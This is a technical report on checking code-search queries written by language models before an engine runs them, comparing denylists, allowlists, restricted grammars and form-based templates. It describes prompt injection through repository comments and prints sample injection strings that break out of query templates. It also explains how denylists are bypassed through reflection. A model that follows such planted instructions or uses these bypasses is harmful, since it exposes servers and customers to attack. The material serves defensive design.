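# Checking Code-Search Queries Written by Language Models Before They Run

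## How a model's search query reaches the code

Code search means finding the places in a program's source that fit some description, such as every call to a certain function or every class that inherits from another. In *Code Search*, Di Grazia and Pradel (2022) survey thirty years of code-search tools and define a query as an explicit expression of what the searcher intends. In some newer tools, the searcher is a language model, a program that writes text, including code, in reply to a prompt. The model writes the query, and an ordinary program, the engine, runs it over the code and returns whatever matches.

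The model's text is only a proposed query until the engine runs it. A service can add guards, which are checks in ordinary code outside the model that can refuse a proposed query, change it or stop it partway through. How much the guards have to do depends mostly on the language the query is written in.

### Why models search instead of reading

Most repositories (a repository is a project's whole collection of source files) are too large for a model to simply read. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) reports that GGML, a library for neural network arithmetic, has 1,151 files and about 246,000 lines. At ten tokens a line (a token is a fragment of text that a model takes in as one unit), that is roughly two and a half million tokens. GGML is not especially large. The Linux kernel, for example, has millions of lines.

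Lekssays had an agent (a model that calls tools in a loop) audit how GGML handles memory. The agent first got the total number of methods (8,667) and calls (198,006). It then ran queries that found 54 places where the code allocates memory and more than 300 potentially dangerous operations. Finally, it read the code around the suspicious ones, rather than going through the files in order.

Size is only half of it. Nazari, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions*, asked which constructors in a Java codebase call a method that a subclass can override. The codebase had four such places. Gemini 3 Pro reported eight, all wrong. Claude Code, an agent that works by running text searches and piecing the output together, reported two, also wrong, and its answer varied from run to run. One question on one codebase says little about models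 in general, and newer ones may well do better. But the case for an engine doesn't rest on their failing. An engine checks every method in its database against the same condition, and gives the same answer tomorrow. The programmers in Nazari and colleagues' user study liked this: none had used the query language before, yet a glance at the query reassured them that the search had covered everything. (It had covered everything that met the condition as written, which is a weaker guarantee than it feels like.)

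### One question, four kinds of query

Suppose a company runs a service that answers security questions about its customers' Java repositories, and a customer asks where data from a web request reaches code that launches a process. If a visitor's text ends up inside a command, the visitor may be able to run their own commands on the server. CodeQL has a ready-made query for this weakness, and the query's documentation page, *Uncontrolled command line*, gives the weakness a severity score of 9.8. Java programs usually launch processes through `Runtime.exec` or `ProcessBuilder`, and Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, covers both in its guide to the problem. The model must turn the customer's question into a query that an engine can run, and it can choose from four kinds.

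The weakest is a regular expression, a pattern over characters:

`Runtime\.getRuntime\(\)\.exec\(`

This finds every line with that text, including lines inside comments. It misses a program that stores the runtime object in a variable and calls `exec` on the variable a line later. It also doesn't show where the command came from.

A syntax pattern looks like code with holes in it:

`$RUNTIME.exec(...)`

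In Semgrep's *Pattern syntax*, the capitals after the dollar sign stand for any single expression, and the three dots stand for any number of arguments. A similar tool, ast-grep, parses the pattern into a syntax tree, which labels the parts of a text as calls, names, strings and so on, and then looks for the same structure in the code. Comments no longer match, and the stored variable no longer matters, but the pattern will also match an `exec` method on an unrelated object.

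CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, works on a database of the program: its types, its calls, the order in which statements can run, the paths along which values travel. A logic query states conditions, and the engine returns the rows that meet them:

`from MethodCall c where c.getMethod().hasName("exec") select c`

Longer queries of the same sort can follow a value all the way from the request to the launch.

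The last kind is a graph query in a general programming language. Joern, an open-source analysis tool, builds a code property graph, which joins a program's syntax, control flow and data dependences so that one query can draw on all of them. Joern's *Code Property Graph* page sets out the parts. A node is a piece of the program, such as a method or a local variable, and carries a type and some attributes, such as a name. An edge has a direction and a label: a CONTAINS edge from a method to a variable records that the variable sits inside the method. The query language, CPGQL, lives inside Scala, a general-purpose programming language. A query starts from the whole graph, `cpg`, and moves on step by step, as in this one from Joern's collection of sample queries:

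`cpg.method("java.lang.Runtime.exec").callIn`

It goes to the method, then to every call of it. The customer's question takes only a little more:

`cpg.call.name("exec").argument.reachableBy(cpg.call.name("getParameter")).l`

`getParameter` is the usual Java call for reading one field of a web request. The query looks for paths by which data from `getParameter` can reach an argument of `exec`, and lists the calls where those paths begin. It misses every process started through `ProcessBuilder`, and no safety check will catch that gap.

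These kinds overlap somewhat, so the important thing about a given tool is what its query language permits. Semgrep, for instance, also has a mode in which a rule names sources (places where untrusted data enters) and sinks (places where it does harm), and the engine looks for a route between them.

Security queries often need more than pattern matching. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined the operations used in 290 CodeQL queries for security flaws. Nearly all (98.6%) looked things up by name, but 70.7% also tracked the flow of values, and 49.7% followed the graph of which function calls which. A service that accepted only regular expressions, as a precaution, could not express most of these queries. Even codebadger, which Lekssays built largely to spare models from writing CPGQL, keeps a tool that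 runs raw CPGQL. The agent used it in the GGML audit to find allocations whose size expression contained arithmetic.

### What a bad query can do

A regular expression or a plain syntax pattern can take too long or return the wrong lines. CodeQL is far more expressive but adds few other risks. According to CodeQL's *About the QL language*, its language, QL, has no variable assignment or file operations. A badly written query can still use hours of computing time, but it cannot delete a file. The engine compiles each query into a variant of Datalog, a logic programming language, and evaluates it against the database. CodeQL's *Evaluation of QL programs* describes the results as sets of tuples, which are in effect the rows of a table.

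With CPGQL the list gets much longer. Take a harmless query from Joern's *Traversal Basics*:

`cpg.method.filter(_.isExternal == false).name.toList`

The query lists the methods that the program itself defines. The part inside the brackets after `filter` is a Scala function, which can do anything a Scala program can, including opening files, making network connections and starting processes. Joern's *Server* page shows how to send queries over a network, and one example command prints "remote execution vector" on the server. The page warns that the server gives remote access to an interpreter, has no sandboxing (restrictions on what the code can access), and is not a security boundary.

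A two-character operator can give a search a side effect. In Joern, `cpg.method.name` refers to the names of all methods. The line `cpg.method.name #> outFile`, from Joern's *Interpreter* page, uses the `#>` operator to write those names to a file.

How much a query language can express about code is separate from how much it can do to the machine, and a guard has more to check when the language can do more to the machine. CodeQL can express a lot about code but can do very little to the machine. Pattern tools aren't inherently safe either. Semgrep once had an option that let rules run arbitrary code, `--dangerously-allow-arbitrary-code-execution-from-rules`, which Semgrep (2022) lists among the deprecated options removed in June 2022.

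Harmless queries can also use the full language. One of Joern's own sample queries checks a setting in Android apps. It imports Java's XML parser, defines a parsing function, and runs that function over the app's configuration file. A guard that refuses any query containing `import` would also refuse this useful query, which would be a false rejection.

### Where bad queries come from

Most bad queries are probably just mistakes. Joern and CodeQL each offer several thousand functions, as Li and colleagues point out, and models see few examples of either language in training. CodeQL also has different names for a method call in Java and in Python. Lekssays reports that models often invent CPGQL functions when a query needs several steps through the graph. On the blog Shape of Code, a programmer reports asking several models about QL, and all of them wrongly described it as having assignment,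 like other languages.

Some mistakes are subtler. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a system that uses a model trained to write CPGQL, also describes what other models got wrong. In one example, DeepSeek-v3 would search for the addition `a + b` by writing `cpg.call.code('a + b')`. Joern takes that argument as a regular expression, in which a plus sign means "one or more of the character before", here a space. The query therefore matches an `a` and a `b` with at least two spaces between them, and never matches `a + b`. Joern's older documentation also warned that faulty queries often run for a very long time on large codebases. Newer models presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but a single faulty query can still tie up a server.

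The second source is the user. A customer of the service might carelessly ask it to list every method in a huge repository. Another might ask it to save the results in a system directory, or to compare the repository with someone else's file, and a helpful model may write Scala that does so. Unchecked model output is a familiar enough hazard that code scanners now have rules for it. AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) lists a new rule that flags Python programs that pass text from a model to a dangerous place, such as a shell command, a database or Python's own functions for running code, without cleaning it first.

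The third source is the code being searched. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Here the material is a repository, parts of which strangers may have written. Comments reach the model because they are useful evidence. Li and colleagues, for example, have their model read function names and comments to work out which operations need special permission, and Joern's queries can return comments directly. Someone who gets a comment into the repository could therefore use it to tell the model to write a query that does more than search.

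The same route exists in a genetics tool that does no code search. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes Python functions that compute features of DNA and RNA sequences, and the system runs them. The prompts include rows of the user's data, so a malicious data file could steer the model into writing malicious code. The system has checks to guard against this.

A guard checks only the query, so it has to treat a stray file operation the same way whether it came from a confused model, a pushy customer or a malicious comment in the code. A list of forbidden words may stop every accidental file write for a year and still fail in the first hour against someone trying to get around it, because an attacker, unlike a mistake, can adapt to the guard.

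### The order of the checks

Back to the customer's question. Say the service gives its model two engines, a regular-expression search and Joern, and allows each query 2,000 characters, 30 seconds and 150 results. (The numbers are illustrative. Nobody should copy them.)

The model reads the question and proposes the `reachableBy` query above. Ordinary code then takes the next steps. *Less Is More* (2026), a comparison of ways to let models query Joern, recommends this general split, in which the model interprets the request and deterministic code handles the rest.

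First, a parser turns the query's text into a syntax tree. If the text doesn't parse, the query goes no further. A missing bracket is enough to make parsing fail, as is an incomplete expression in Semgrep.

The query then goes through two content checks. The dangerous-token filter searches for listed words, calls and symbols, such as `import` or the `#>` that writes to a file. The shape check tests whether the query starts from `cpg`, uses only steps that the service allows, and has values of the right type. Both checks come after parsing because a tree can show whether `exec` is a call in the query or a string the query is searching for. In the customer's query `exec` is a string, and the query passes both checks.

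The next check is the size limit. The query has about 75 characters, well under the limit of 2,000. Counting characters doesn't require the tree, so a service can sensibly do it before parsing, so that the parser never receives enormous inputs. Limits on nesting or on the number of clauses can only be checked once the parser has built the tree.

The engine runs the query only at this point, and the service stops it if it hasn't finished after 30 seconds. Even a short query can be slow, because it can make the engine search the whole graph. A query that finishes returns candidates, which are places in the code that somebody still has to examine. The candidate cap keeps at most 150 of them.

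Across all these steps, the code that runs must be the same code that passed the checks. In *SeqMaestro*, the guard inspects the syntax tree of the model's Python and then compiles that same tree, without parsing the text again. A service that checks a string and then pastes it into a longer Scala script loses this property, because the engine parses a script that the guard did not check. *SeqMaestro* also acknowledges that such checks make accidents and casual misuse difficult, but that only isolating the process stops a patient adversary with a Python interpreter. The system does not isolate the process. Joern's warning about its server amounts to the same thing for Scala, so the query should run in an isolated process, however good the earlier checks are.

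Last, the candidates go back to the model, which may propose another query. If the query was refused, the model instead receives an error message so that it can submit a corrected version. This is the repair loop. Either way, the model's next prompt is longer, and after a successful search it contains text from the repository, including comments.

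## Filtering dangerous words and calls

How well a dangerous-token filter works depends on what counts as a match for a listed word. Suppose the company's engineers start with four entries borrowed from a Python project: `exec` and `eval`, which run a string as code; `open`, which opens a file; and `os`, the module for dealing with the operating system.

### From raw text to syntax tree

The simplest filter searches the query's raw text for each entry. Take the sample query from Joern's public database that finds calls to `Runtime.exec`:

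`({cpg.method("java.lang.Runtime.exec").callIn}).l`

This query launches nothing and only lists the calls. But the letters `exec` are in it, so the filter refuses it.

A substring search ignores where a word begins and what it is for, so it can reject harmless queries. Joern's queries for SQL injection and for truncated string lengths both contain `eval` because they use `evalType`, a step that selects expressions by their type. Its use-after-free query contains `os` because it uses `postDominatedBy`. A borrowed list can cause such refusals without adding any safety, as `os` does here, because it is a Python module and CPGQL is Scala. Even a comment that mentions `exec` gets a query rejected.

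A better filter starts by running a lexer, the first stage of a compiler, to split the query into words, strings, numbers and operators. `evalType` and `postDominatedBy` are then each a single word, so neither matches the list. The text `"java.lang.Runtime.exec"` is a single string, so Joern's query passes if the filter compares only words with its list.

Tokens alone don't show how a word is used. A model might write `val open = cpg.call.name("open")`, which stores search results in a variable named `open`, and the filter would reject the line because of that name. Ignoring strings is also risky in Scala, where a string can contain code. Joern's query for the C function `strncpy` builds a search pattern with `s"${dst.code}.*\\[.*"`, and Scala evaluates the expression in braces. A proper Scala lexer separates that expression from the string around it, but a homemade filter that discards everything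 between quotation marks would miss it.

A more sophisticated filter parses the query and applies the denylist to the syntax tree. For Joern's query, the tree has a call to `method` on `cpg`, with a string as its only argument, and then `callIn` applied to the result. It has no call to `exec`, so the query passes, as does the line with the variable `open`. The tree also shows which call each string belongs to, so the filter can treat the same class name differently in different calls, which a token filter can't do. The name is a search term when passed to `cpg.method`, but may be a step towards running something when passed to a function that loads classes.

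A plain syntax tree has no types, so the call `job.exec()` looks the same whether `job` launches processes or is a harmless object with a method of that name. A blocklist also lets through any dangerous operation that isn't on it.

An allowlist reverses the burden. The filter walks the same tree but refuses every call, operator and import that isn't on its list. With `exec`, `eval` and `open` on the denylists, and variables and a few dozen ordinary Joern steps on the allowlist, the four filters would treat these fragments as follows:

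| Part of a query | Substring search | Lexer tokens | Denylist on the tree | Allowlist on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cpg.method("java.lang.Runtime.exec").callIn` | refuses | allows | allows | allows |
| `target.evalType("(g?)int")` | refuses | allows | allows | allows, if `evalType` is listed |
| `val open = cpg.call.name("open")` | refuses | refuses | allows | allows |
| `Runtime.getRuntime().exec(command)` | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
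| `cpg.method.name #> outFile` | allows | allows | allows | refuses |

The last line writes to a file. Only the allowlist blocks it, and the engineers don't need to know about `#>` for this to work.

### Security searches name dangerous functions

A query that lists a program's longest methods has little reason to contain `exec`, but a security query often has to, because it finds dangerous calls by naming the function. Nearly all the CodeQL security queries that Li and colleagues examined look things up by name, and many of those names are presumably the kind found on denylists.

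Joern's query for race conditions between file operations lists 29 operations, including `open`, `chmod`, `rename` and `unlink` (which deletes a file). It looks for code that acts on the same path twice, since an attacker may be able to swap the file in between. The query contains these operations only as quoted names and does not act on any files itself, but a substring filter that the company installed to stop queries from deleting files would still reject it. Crude filters therefore wrongly reject the searches a security service exists to run. Deleting entries from the filter until the complaints stop would also weaken it against real calls.

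Filtering dangerous words can also block harmless log searches. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes Sieve, a system in which a model writes a Python or Bash script to answer an analyst's question about a log file. Sieve scans the tokens of each Bash script and rejects `rm`, `mv`, `sudo` and redirection. But an analyst may well want every line that mentions `sudo`, the command for acting as an administrator. If the scan rejects that word wherever it appears, it will block `grep sudo`, which only searches for the word.

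Sieve checks Python scripts by walking the syntax tree. It rejects forbidden imports such as `subprocess`, calls such as `eval` and `exec`, and any operation that writes to the file system. It also rejects a script that never refers to the log file it is supposed to read, though this checks more for usefulness than for danger.

Even a tree-based filter can reject many scripts written to answer harmless questions. Luo and colleagues tested Sieve on 133 questions about five kinds of log, none of which required changing anything. The prompt prohibited writing files or opening network connections, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro had only one attempt at each question, the safety check rejected its scripts for 23% of queries on average. The rate ranged from zero on some question sets to 50% on the harder questions about Linux audit logs. It is unclear how many of the rejected scripts would have done any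 damage. In normal use, Sieve returns the error to the model, which usually fixes the script.

With GPT-5.4, the same check rejected nothing. The false-rejection rate therefore depends on both the model and the filter, so a company that switches models should measure it again.

### Why denylists leak

A denylist has to include every dangerous operation under every name a program can use to reach it, so the list can get long. In Mukherjee and Tanjim's *MoMHa* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code writes harnesses, Python programs that build a model's prompts, route its calls and read its answers. A filter called AST-GUARD checks each harness's syntax tree before the harness runs. The paper lists 16 banned modules (and mentions "others"), 13 banned calls and 8 banned attributes. An attribute is the name after a dot, such as `system` in `os.system`.

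At least six of those entries block ways to launch a process: the modules `os` and `subprocess`, and the attributes `system`, `popen`, `Popen` and `check_output`. A denylist for CPGQL would need to include Java's `Runtime.exec` and `ProcessBuilder`, Scala's process library, and any other accessible library that starts processes. Because AST-GUARD has no type information, it refuses `.system` on any object, including one that only describes the operating system.

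Reflection makes the problem much worse. It lets a running program look up classes and functions by name, and the name can be a string that the program has built or read from somewhere. The syntax tree then contains a call to a lookup function instead of a call with the forbidden name. Checking against a list of forbidden names cannot determine what the string will be when the program uses it. Java has reflection, Scala inherits it, and Python has several equivalents. A lot of legitimate software depends on these features.

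Functions that run strings as code raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since one string can contain a whole program. The tree-based filter described earlier allowed `"java.lang.Runtime.exec"` because it was only a string. This is safe only if nothing in the query can turn a string into code.

Filter writers ban names that can lead to dangerous calls, as well as the calls themselves. AST-GUARD bans `getattr`, `globals`, `locals` and `importlib`, which are harmless alone but can give access to something harmful. *SeqMaestro*, the genetics tool, describes a filter that rejects attribute names beginning with a double underscore. In Python, such attributes can lead from an object to its class, and from there to much of the running program. These bans cover only the routes somebody knew about. There may be others, and the next version of a library may add one.

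A filter may also have to allow dangerous calls that a task needs. AST-GUARD permits `eval` and `compile` for mathematical tasks, because their harnesses need to evaluate expressions that arrive as text. The tree check then covers only the outer program, because whatever `eval` receives is still a string when the filter runs. This trade-off is defensible because Mukherjee and Tanjim have a sandbox behind the filter, but it would be reckless without one.

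An allowlist can have gaps too, but they are much easier to find, because a query that needs a missing harmless step fails and somebody complains. A dangerous operation missing from a denylist causes no visible problem until someone uses it.

### Allowlists in working systems

*ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of this filtering. ChatDBG lets a model run commands in a debugger, a tool for pausing and examining a program. One command evaluates an expression and prints the result, so a model could in principle use it to delete files. For Python, ChatDBG checks that every function in the model's command is on an allowlist, which the user can change. In a sample session, the model runs `p len(stats)` to see how many values an array holds, so the list has to include `len`.

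For C, C++ and other native code, ChatDBG refuses every command that calls a function. Levin and colleagues explain that the origin of native code is harder to track and that these languages are more permissive. The model can still read variables, which is enough for a good deal of debugging. Code search can't use this rule, since a CPGQL query is little more than a chain of function calls. Levin and colleagues evaluated how well ChatDBG diagnoses and fixes bugs, so their results provide no evidence about the filter.

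*SeqMaestro* describes stricter rules for the Python functions that its model writes. The code may import only from a short list of modules, and the filter rejects any reference to `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr`. At the top level, a file may contain only imports and function definitions, because any other statement there would run as soon as Python loaded the file. The code then runs with a minimal set of built-in functions, so a dangerous call that gets past the filter may still fail because the function is unavailable.

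The system discards any function that fails and counts the failures, so a shrinking supply of candidates reveals a prompt that has started to produce unusable code. A code-search service could keep the same count. A sudden jump might mean that a new model keeps making the same mistake, or that someone has planted instructions in a repository.

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Capital One that lets each user configure which parts of Python a program may use. The configuration in the paper's safety test permits 25 built-in functions, eight standard modules and a fixed list of syntax elements. It also forbids `exec` and `eval` by name, though neither is among the 25, presumably to guard against a mistake in the allowlist.

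*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also combines a list of what is allowed with a list of what is forbidden. Its agent answers questions about medicines by writing short Python programs that fetch records from databases. The programs may import only four modules and use only a short list of built-in functions. The filter rejects some syntax, including `while` loops, class definitions and anonymous functions. A wrapper around the database object blocks the attributes that lead into Python's internals.

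That ban on anonymous functions suits short programs that fetch records, but it would work badly for CPGQL. Steps such as `filter` take a small function as their argument, and many of Joern's own queries use them. An allowlist for CPGQL therefore has to check the code inside those functions as well as the chain of steps, because that code can be arbitrary Scala.

An allowlist entry also permits everything that the listed function can do. For example, the company could stop refusing Joern's query for Android settings by allowlisting Java's XML parser, which the query needs. But some XML parsers, depending on their settings, will load other files or web addresses that a document mentions, and the document here comes from a customer's repository. Joern's query switches off the loading of external entities and external document definitions before it parses anything, but the entry would also permit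 a query that leaves this loading on. The company would be safer writing its own parsing function that always switches the loading off, and allowlisting only that function.

### How the filters did in tests

Shinde and colleagues report the most detailed test. They took the correct solutions from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small Python problems, and had the model Llama 3.3 70B rewrite them to include one of twelve weaknesses, ranging from code injection to infinite loops. People read the results and removed the faulty ones, which left 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and correctly ran 98.1% of the safe programs. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that relies on regular expressions and semantic rules, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

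The 98.1% shows only how well the allowlist fits the programs it was written for. Shinde and colleagues wrote the list by hand to give the safe programs the minimum they needed, then tuned it slightly. A code-search service will keep receiving queries that its engineers had not seen when they wrote their list, so they should expect it to refuse more of them.

The perfect block rate is good evidence that plainly dangerous code gets blocked, but very little evidence that an attacker's code would be. Llama was instructed to write injected code strong enough to hamper the running of the system. It was not instructed to get past a filter, and it had no chance to see a refusal and try again.

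Of the 470 programs STELP blocked, it stopped 311 for calling a function that wasn't on the allowlist, 22 for an unlisted import and 5 for forbidden syntax. The allowlist therefore accounts for roughly 338 of the blocks, or 72%. Another 70 programs contained an obvious endless loop, and 32 hit limits on time, call depth or nested loops. The remaining 30 ended in errors such as a missing key or a division by zero, and ordinary Python would probably have stopped most of those by itself.

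The comparison with CodeShield is lopsided. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that CodeShield covers only two of the twelve weaknesses, and it had no list fitted to the safe programs. The comparison does show that a tailored allowlist can beat a general-purpose scanner at a narrow job, and checking queries for a code-search service is also a narrow job.

A more precise filter usually adds too little delay to justify using a cruder one. Across 262 programs, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to the running time, although the worst case was 520 milliseconds. Those figures include both checking the code beforehand and supervising it as it runs.

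The other numbers are less informative. Mukherjee and Tanjim report a structural safety score of 1.00 in all 17 of MoMHa's task areas and note that this holds by construction. The score consists largely of the checks that AST-GUARD enforces, so any program that passes AST-GUARD will score well. An earlier system scored 0.00 in two areas because its programs didn't parse, but a program that doesn't parse can't run and so can't do harm. The score therefore measures conformity to the rules more than safety.

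Wang and colleagues report that their filter rejects fewer than 1% of generated programs, far below Sieve's 23%, but their programs are short and do one narrow task. A rejection also does little harm in their system because it falls back on a fixed retrieval function, whereas a code-search service has no such fallback for an unusual question.

### The code that passes must be the code that runs

A filter's result may not hold if the engine runs something slightly different from what the filter examined, so *SeqMaestro* compiles the same tree it checked.

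STELP also works from the tree, but it executes the program one statement at a time and enforces some of its rules as it goes. In an example from Shinde and colleagues, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and, on its last line, tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the program at that line, after the database has already changed. For a search that only reads, a late refusal just wastes time, but a query with side effects needs its whole tree checked before any of it runs.

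Sieve runs its scripts in a separate process, so the Python interpreter has to parse the text again. If that interpreter is the same version as the one the filter uses, the two parses should agree. Bash is harder to check because the shell substitutes variables and expands patterns after the script's tokens are scanned but before a command runs, so the words that run may not be the words that were scanned.

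A service built on Joern has a similar gap because its filter sits outside Joern, so the filter parses the Scala once and Joern's interpreter parses it again. The service should at least send exactly the text it checked. It would be better to generate new text from the approved tree and send that, which removes anything the filter's parser skipped. The service should also give each query a new session, because if definitions carry over, an earlier query can change what an allowed name means.

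*SeqMaestro* cautions that only process isolation stops a patient adversary. This applies to the other filters too, so none of them is a security boundary. Luo and colleagues call Sieve's protections against planted log lines, which include a sandbox, "defense-in-depth measures, not guarantees". ChatDBG has an `--unsafe` option that turns its filter off, for use on machines that are already isolated.

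## Restricting the form of a query

The filters described so far check a program for problems after the model has written it. A service can avoid much of this work by limiting what the model can send. If the model can send only a type of search and a couple of names, it cannot send a file operation.

Designs differ in how much of the query the model writes. The least restrictive let it write ordinary CPGQL with fewer functions to choose from, while the most restrictive only let it choose from a list of options.

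### A smaller query language

*Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes MoCQ, a system in which a model writes whole Joern or CodeQL queries to find a given type of vulnerability. MoCQ first collects each tool's functions from its documentation and source code. A model then selects the functions that common queries need, which reduces the set from 4,591 to 2,387 for Joern and from 12,934 to 4,268 for CodeQL.

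The prompt describes these functions and includes a short grammar, a set of rules for how the parts of a query fit together. Two of the rules for Joern are roughly:

`traversal ::= cpg_start . step_chain`

`step_chain ::= step | step . step_chain`

The first rule defines a query as a starting point followed by a dot and a chain of steps. The second defines a chain as one step, optionally followed by a dot and another chain. The customer's query about process launches follows both rules. It starts at `cpg.call` and continues with the steps `name`, `argument` and `reachableBy`. The brackets after `reachableBy` hold another query that starts at `cpg.call`.

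Li and colleagues reprint a failed query by GPT-4o that doesn't fit the grammar because it starts from `code.call`. The query also looks for operations named `assignment`, but Joern's name for them is `<operator>.assignment`. The grammar can't catch this second mistake because it accepts any string in that position.

MoCQ wrote much better queries in the reduced language. Li and colleagues gave it 212 known vulnerabilities, with up to 20 attempts at each, and counted a success when a query found the vulnerability. MoCQ succeeded on 77.4% of them with the reduced language, 50.0% with a description of the full language, and 9.9% with no description. Queries in the reduced language also did better on projects that MoCQ had not seen, with an average F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.31 for the full language. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms.

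MoCQ's restricted query language lost some expressive power. Li and colleagues sampled 50 of the functions that MoCQ had dropped from the language and found equivalents for 45, so perhaps a tenth of the dropped functions have no substitute.

The subset can't be relied on to block unsafe queries, because a model can ignore a description in its prompt. MoCQ does check syntax against the grammar, and a service could also refuse every query that uses an unlisted function. But a model chose the 2,387 listed functions for usefulness, not safety, and that is a lot to vet. A single rule that allows any Scala function inside `filter` would let queries use all of Scala again. A company that wants safety from a subset should probably start with a few dozen steps and add to them slowly.

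### A form for the model to fill in

One of the designs in *Less Is More* has the model write no CPGQL at all. The model fills in a form in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and a piece of ordinary code called a mapper turns the form into a query. The form offers five types of query, ten possible output columns, and three kinds of start or end point for a data flow. Modelled on the sample form in *Less Is More*, the customer's question might look like this:

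```
{
  "query_type": "data_flow",
  "source": { "kind": "call", "name": "getParameter" },
  "sink": { "kind": "call", "name": "exec" },
  "output_columns": ["code", "lineNumber"]
}
```

The company's mapper would read `data_flow` and pick the template for that type, which has a gap for the sink and another for the source:

`SINK.argument.reachableBy(SOURCE)`

The sink is a call named `exec`, so the mapper writes `cpg.call.name("exec")` in its place. The source becomes `cpg.call.name("getParameter")`. The output columns turn into a final step that extracts the text and line number of each result:

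`cpg.call.name("exec").argument.reachableBy(cpg.call.name("getParameter")).map(n => (n.code, n.lineNumber)).l`

This is the query from the start of the report, with columns added. The `map` step contains a small Scala function, and functions like this make an allowlist for CPGQL hard to write. This one isn't a problem because the company's engineers wrote it and the model can't change it.

Filling in the form still requires some knowledge of Java. The customer asked about launching a process, and the model had to map this to `exec`. It would have to send a second form with a different sink to cover `ProcessBuilder` as well.

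Checking the form takes little code. The mapper rejects a query type that isn't one of the five, a column that isn't one of the ten, or a data flow with no sink. It should also reject fields it doesn't recognise. If a model adds `"exclude_tests": true` and the mapper ignores it without reporting an error, the customer gets results from test files but believes those files were excluded.

### Why each field still needs checking

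The `name` field is free text, so the model can still put anything there. Suppose the mapper simply pastes the value between two quotation marks, and the model, following a malicious comment in the repository, supplies this name:

`exec").l; println("hello"); //`

The finished query then begins:

`cpg.call.name("exec").l; println("hello"); //").argument`

The quotation mark in the value closes the string early, the semicolon starts a new Scala statement, and the two slashes comment out the rest of the template. The server runs a search and then prints a word. Any other Scala statement could replace `println`, so the form fails to block the code it was supposed to block. The form is still valid because the value of `name` is a string, as the field requires.

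This is the same flaw that the customer wants to find. CodeQL's *Building a command line with string concatenation* shows a Java program that appends a user's map coordinates to a command, where a special character such as an ampersand can change what the command does. The corrected program passes the coordinates as a separate item in an array, so the system treats them only as an argument. A mapper that sends Joern its queries as text can't do this, because the value and the code around it are sent in one string.

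The mapper therefore has to escape the value, which means marking special characters so that Scala reads them as part of the string. For example, `"` becomes `\"`. Line breaks and backslashes also need escaping, and backslashes are easy to overlook. If the mapper escapes only quotation marks, a value containing `\"` becomes `\\"`. Scala reads the two backslashes as one literal backslash, and the quotation mark then closes the string. The mapper should also write plain strings, never `s"..."` strings, in which Scala evaluates code.

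Escaping keeps the value inside the string, but Joern then reads the string as a regular expression. For example, one of Joern's sample queries looks for `(?i)gets`, where the part in brackets means "ignore case". A name of `.*` needs no escaping and matches every call in the program. A legitimate search for a nested Java class by its full name finds nothing, because that name contains a dollar sign, which means "end of the text" in a regular expression.

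Joern also has a step called `nameExact`, which compares names literally. A form could use it by default and have a separate field for patterns, with its own checks. The form would be much less useful without patterns, because a model often doesn't know the exact name it is searching for.

The next safeguard is to accept fewer values. Ordinary Java method names consist of letters, digits, underscores and dollar signs. If the field accepts only those characters, the malicious name above fails at its first quotation mark, before any escaping is needed. Where only a few values make sense, the mapper can accept only those. For command lines, CodeQL recommends using the user's input to choose among strings fixed in the program. This works for query types, columns and well-known sinks, but not for method names that the customer's own programmers invented.

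The service can also use its existing parser to check the finished query. It can parse the mapper's output and compare the tree with the one it expects from the template, where each value is a single string in a known place. The malicious version has an extra statement, so the service can refuse it even if somebody got the escaping wrong.

### A few search operations as tools

NEO is an agent that looks for privilege escalation, in which a user gains powers they shouldn't have, in programs made of many small services. Li and colleagues designed it around their count of the operations in 290 CodeQL security queries. (Penghui Li led the work on both MoCQ and NEO.) They sorted the operations by hand into four kinds and gave the model one search tool for each:

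| Operation | What the model supplies | Share of the 290 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | a name or a pattern, such as `update.*` | 98.6% |
| Syntax lookup | a kind of code, such as a call or a field access | 73.8% |
| Flow tracking | where the data starts and where it ends up | 70.7% |
| Call graph | a function, and whether to find its callers or the functions it calls | 49.7% |

The customer's question is one flow-tracking search, from `getParameter` to `exec`. NEO's Python code puts the names into a CodeQL template and runs the query. The model can use the same four tools in seven programming languages without needing CodeQL's term for a method call in each. NEO needs about 5,800 lines of CodeQL and 4,300 lines of Python to do this.

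Templates in CodeQL need escaping as much as templates in CPGQL do. Suppose a template searches for calls with `hasName("...")`, and the model supplies this name:

`exec") or not c.getMethod().hasName("`

The query now matches any call whose method is named `exec` or has a non-empty name, so it returns every call in the program. It still can't access a file, but it is no longer the search the model appeared to request, and anyone reading a log of the tool's inputs might miss the difference.

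Li and colleagues tested how much the four operations mattered by removing them and having the model write CodeQL itself. On a set of 42 vulnerabilities, the full system found 39 and the reduced one found 2. Most of the model's own queries had syntax errors. No other change lowered the count as much. NEO found 27 when it could read extra code only once, and 14 when it was limited to a standard list of dangerous operations.

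The set favors NEO because NEO discovered 24 of the 42 vulnerabilities. Without those, the full system scores 15 of 18 and the reduced one at most 2 of 18, which is still a very large difference. The model's age is a better reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and later models make fewer syntax errors, so removing the operations would presumably lower the score less now.

A search in the right form can still return the wrong places. Li and colleagues checked 20 of NEO's searches by hand, five of each kind. The name and syntax lookups were all correct. Of the ten searches that tracked flows or followed the call graph, seven returned too much and five missed something. These errors came from CodeQL rather than the model. CodeQL often can't determine from the source alone which version of a method a program will call.

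NEO's prompt also lets the model fall back on bash commands. This is convenient in a research prototype, but the four operations then provide no protection, because a malicious comment could get the model to use the shell instead.

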